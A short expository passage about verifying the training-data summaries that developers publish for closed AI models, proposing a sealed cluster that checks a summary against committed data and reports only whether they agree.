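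Even a summary with top marks might be false. Outsiders can compare a summary with the data when a developer publishes both, but for a closed model they have to trust the developer. A sealed cluster could check the summary against the committed data and report only whether the two agree. The public would then have a verified summary without the developer disclosing more than the law already required.
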